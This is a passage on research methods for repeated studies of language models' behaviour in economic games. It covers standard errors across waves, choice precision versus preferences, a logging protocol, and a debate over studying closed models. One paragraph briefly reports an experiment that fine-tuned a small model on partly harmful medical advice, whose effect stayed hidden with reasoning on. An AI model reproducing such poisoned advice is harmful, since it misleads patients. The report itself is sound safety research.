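Suppose, with invented data, that a model cooperates in 30% of 200 independent draws in March and 14% of 200 in September. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.14 × 0.86/200) = 0.041.

The fall of 16 percentage points is about four standard errors, with a 95% interval of 8 to 24 points. This is strong evidence that something changed for this one exact prompt.

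The evidence is weaker if the claim covers other wordings. Suppose each wave used ten new wordings with 20 draws each, and half of the variance lies between wordings. The 200 draws then give about as much information as 19 independent ones. The standard error rises to about 13 points, so the same fall is only 1.2 standard errors.

Using the same ten wordings in both waves is much better, because the analyst can calculate the difference between waves for each wording. If the ten differences average 16 points with a standard deviation of 15, the 95% interval for the average is about 5 to 27 points. If the results changed a lot for a few wordings and hardly at all for the rest, the standard deviation might be 30, and the interval would be about −5 to 37.

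Behavior can also vary within a wave. In Facchini's September 2026 wave, GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for elite founders rose from 0.27 standard deviations in the first half of the run to 0.42 in the second. Facchini treats this as instability rather than drift. Each wave should therefore cover several days, with the wordings in random order, because researchers may otherwise mistake a temporary fluctuation for a lasting change.

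#### More precise choices or different preferences

As in the comparison of models before and after training, a fall in cooperation from 30% to 14% could come from a change in choice precision, λ, alone. Suppose the prompt says that the other player has already cooperated, so the choice is between (8, 8) and (10, 0). With a weight of w = 0.1 on the other player's payoff, the utility is 8 for cooperating and 9 for defecting. A λ of 0.85 then gives 30% cooperation, and a λ of 1.8 gives 14%. For one-token answers, cutting the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.47 would produce this change. An analyst who assumed that λ had stayed at 0.85 would conclude that w had fallen from 0.1 to about −0.01, and that the model no longer put any positive weight on the other player's payoff.

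A second choice, between (9, 19) and (10, 0), can separate the explanations, because w = 0.1 now favors the generous option.

| | (8, 8) over (10, 0) | (9, 19) over (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| March | 30% | 70% |
| September, if only λ changed | 14% | 86% |
| September, if only w changed | 14% | 25% |

Standardized effects can mislead in the same way. When Facchini compared an older Mistral model with its successor, the advantage of elite founders rose from 0.23 to 0.51 standard deviations but fell in euros, from about 24,000 to 20,000. The standardized figure rose because the newer model's investments varied much less overall.

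### A protocol for repeated studies

- Request a dated snapshot directly from the developer, and set the temperature, top-p, reasoning effort and token limit wherever the service allows it.
- With every reply, log the time, the requested and returned model names, the system fingerprint and the number of reasoning tokens. Companies' own records may not last. When Facchini needed OpenAI's usage history for September 2025, it no longer reached back that far.
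- Keep every raw reply, including refusals and invalid answers. Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs and could still correct errors in the analysis after the models were gone. With saved moves from a repeated game, later researchers can refit the strategies using a longer list.
- Repeat a small set of anchor games in every wave, with the same wordings. A useful set has the two choices above, a first-round move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a move after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. These seven prompts, in ten wordings with 20 draws each, take 1,400 calls.
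- Run the same design on an open-weight model from a stored file, on the same hardware and software. If its results change too, the researcher's own code or settings are probably responsible.
- State the period the estimate covers. "March 3 to 7, 2026, at medium reasoning effort" is a claim the data can support. A matching wave in September makes it more plausible that the estimate held in between, but it doesn't extend the claim to the following March.

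If the waves don't differ significantly, the report should still state how large a change the study could have missed. Facchini could rule out changes of 0.20 standard deviations for five of the nine effects, but changes of 0.10 for none of them.

A repeat study should compare results with reasoning on and off, because testing only one setting could miss a real change in the network. Kaplan fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on, they seemed unaffected until that share exceeded three quarters.

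### Should researchers use closed models at all?

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, argue that closed models are generally unsuitable for evaluating models, comparing them or explaining their behavior. They give three reasons:

- Past results may not apply to future calls, and they expire when the company withdraws the model. The first draft of Horton and colleagues' experiment, for example, used versions of GPT-3 that are now retired.
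- A chatbot or API may add hidden instructions, filters and other software, so researchers can't attribute its behavior to the language model inside it.
- Companies return text but rarely the full probabilities, and never the internal activity, that many tests require.

Dated snapshots only partly answer the first objection. According to Facchini, Anthropic is the only provider studied that promises without qualification that its fixed model names will keep referring to the same model, and even that promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that these changes can alter a model's output.

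The main defense of studying deployed closed models is that they are the ones people use. Users interact with the network, hidden instructions and filters together, and it doesn't matter to them which part causes a refusal to cooperate. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for research on how deployed systems affect people and society, and as proof that a behavior can occur. An estimate of how a service played on a stated date is useful for both purposes. But it can't support the claim that alignment training made the network more cooperative, because a filter or a hidden instruction could have the same effect.

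Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, who also favor open-weight models, argue that critics often hold language models to a standard that older methods rarely meet. For instance, the same person may code a text differently a year later. Nobody can rerun Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment on the same 266 students at the same point in their lives, either. But another laboratory can recruit similar students, whereas a retired model's successor isn't a new sample from the same population.

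Version changes are less of a problem for findings that hold across many models. In Facchini's study, the preference for elite founders was positive in all sixteen runs of the main pitch, which covered five developers and thirteen months. Its size, however, ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations. Researchers who want a result about games to hold beyond one model version should therefore test whether its direction is the same in many models, and report its size in each model with a date.
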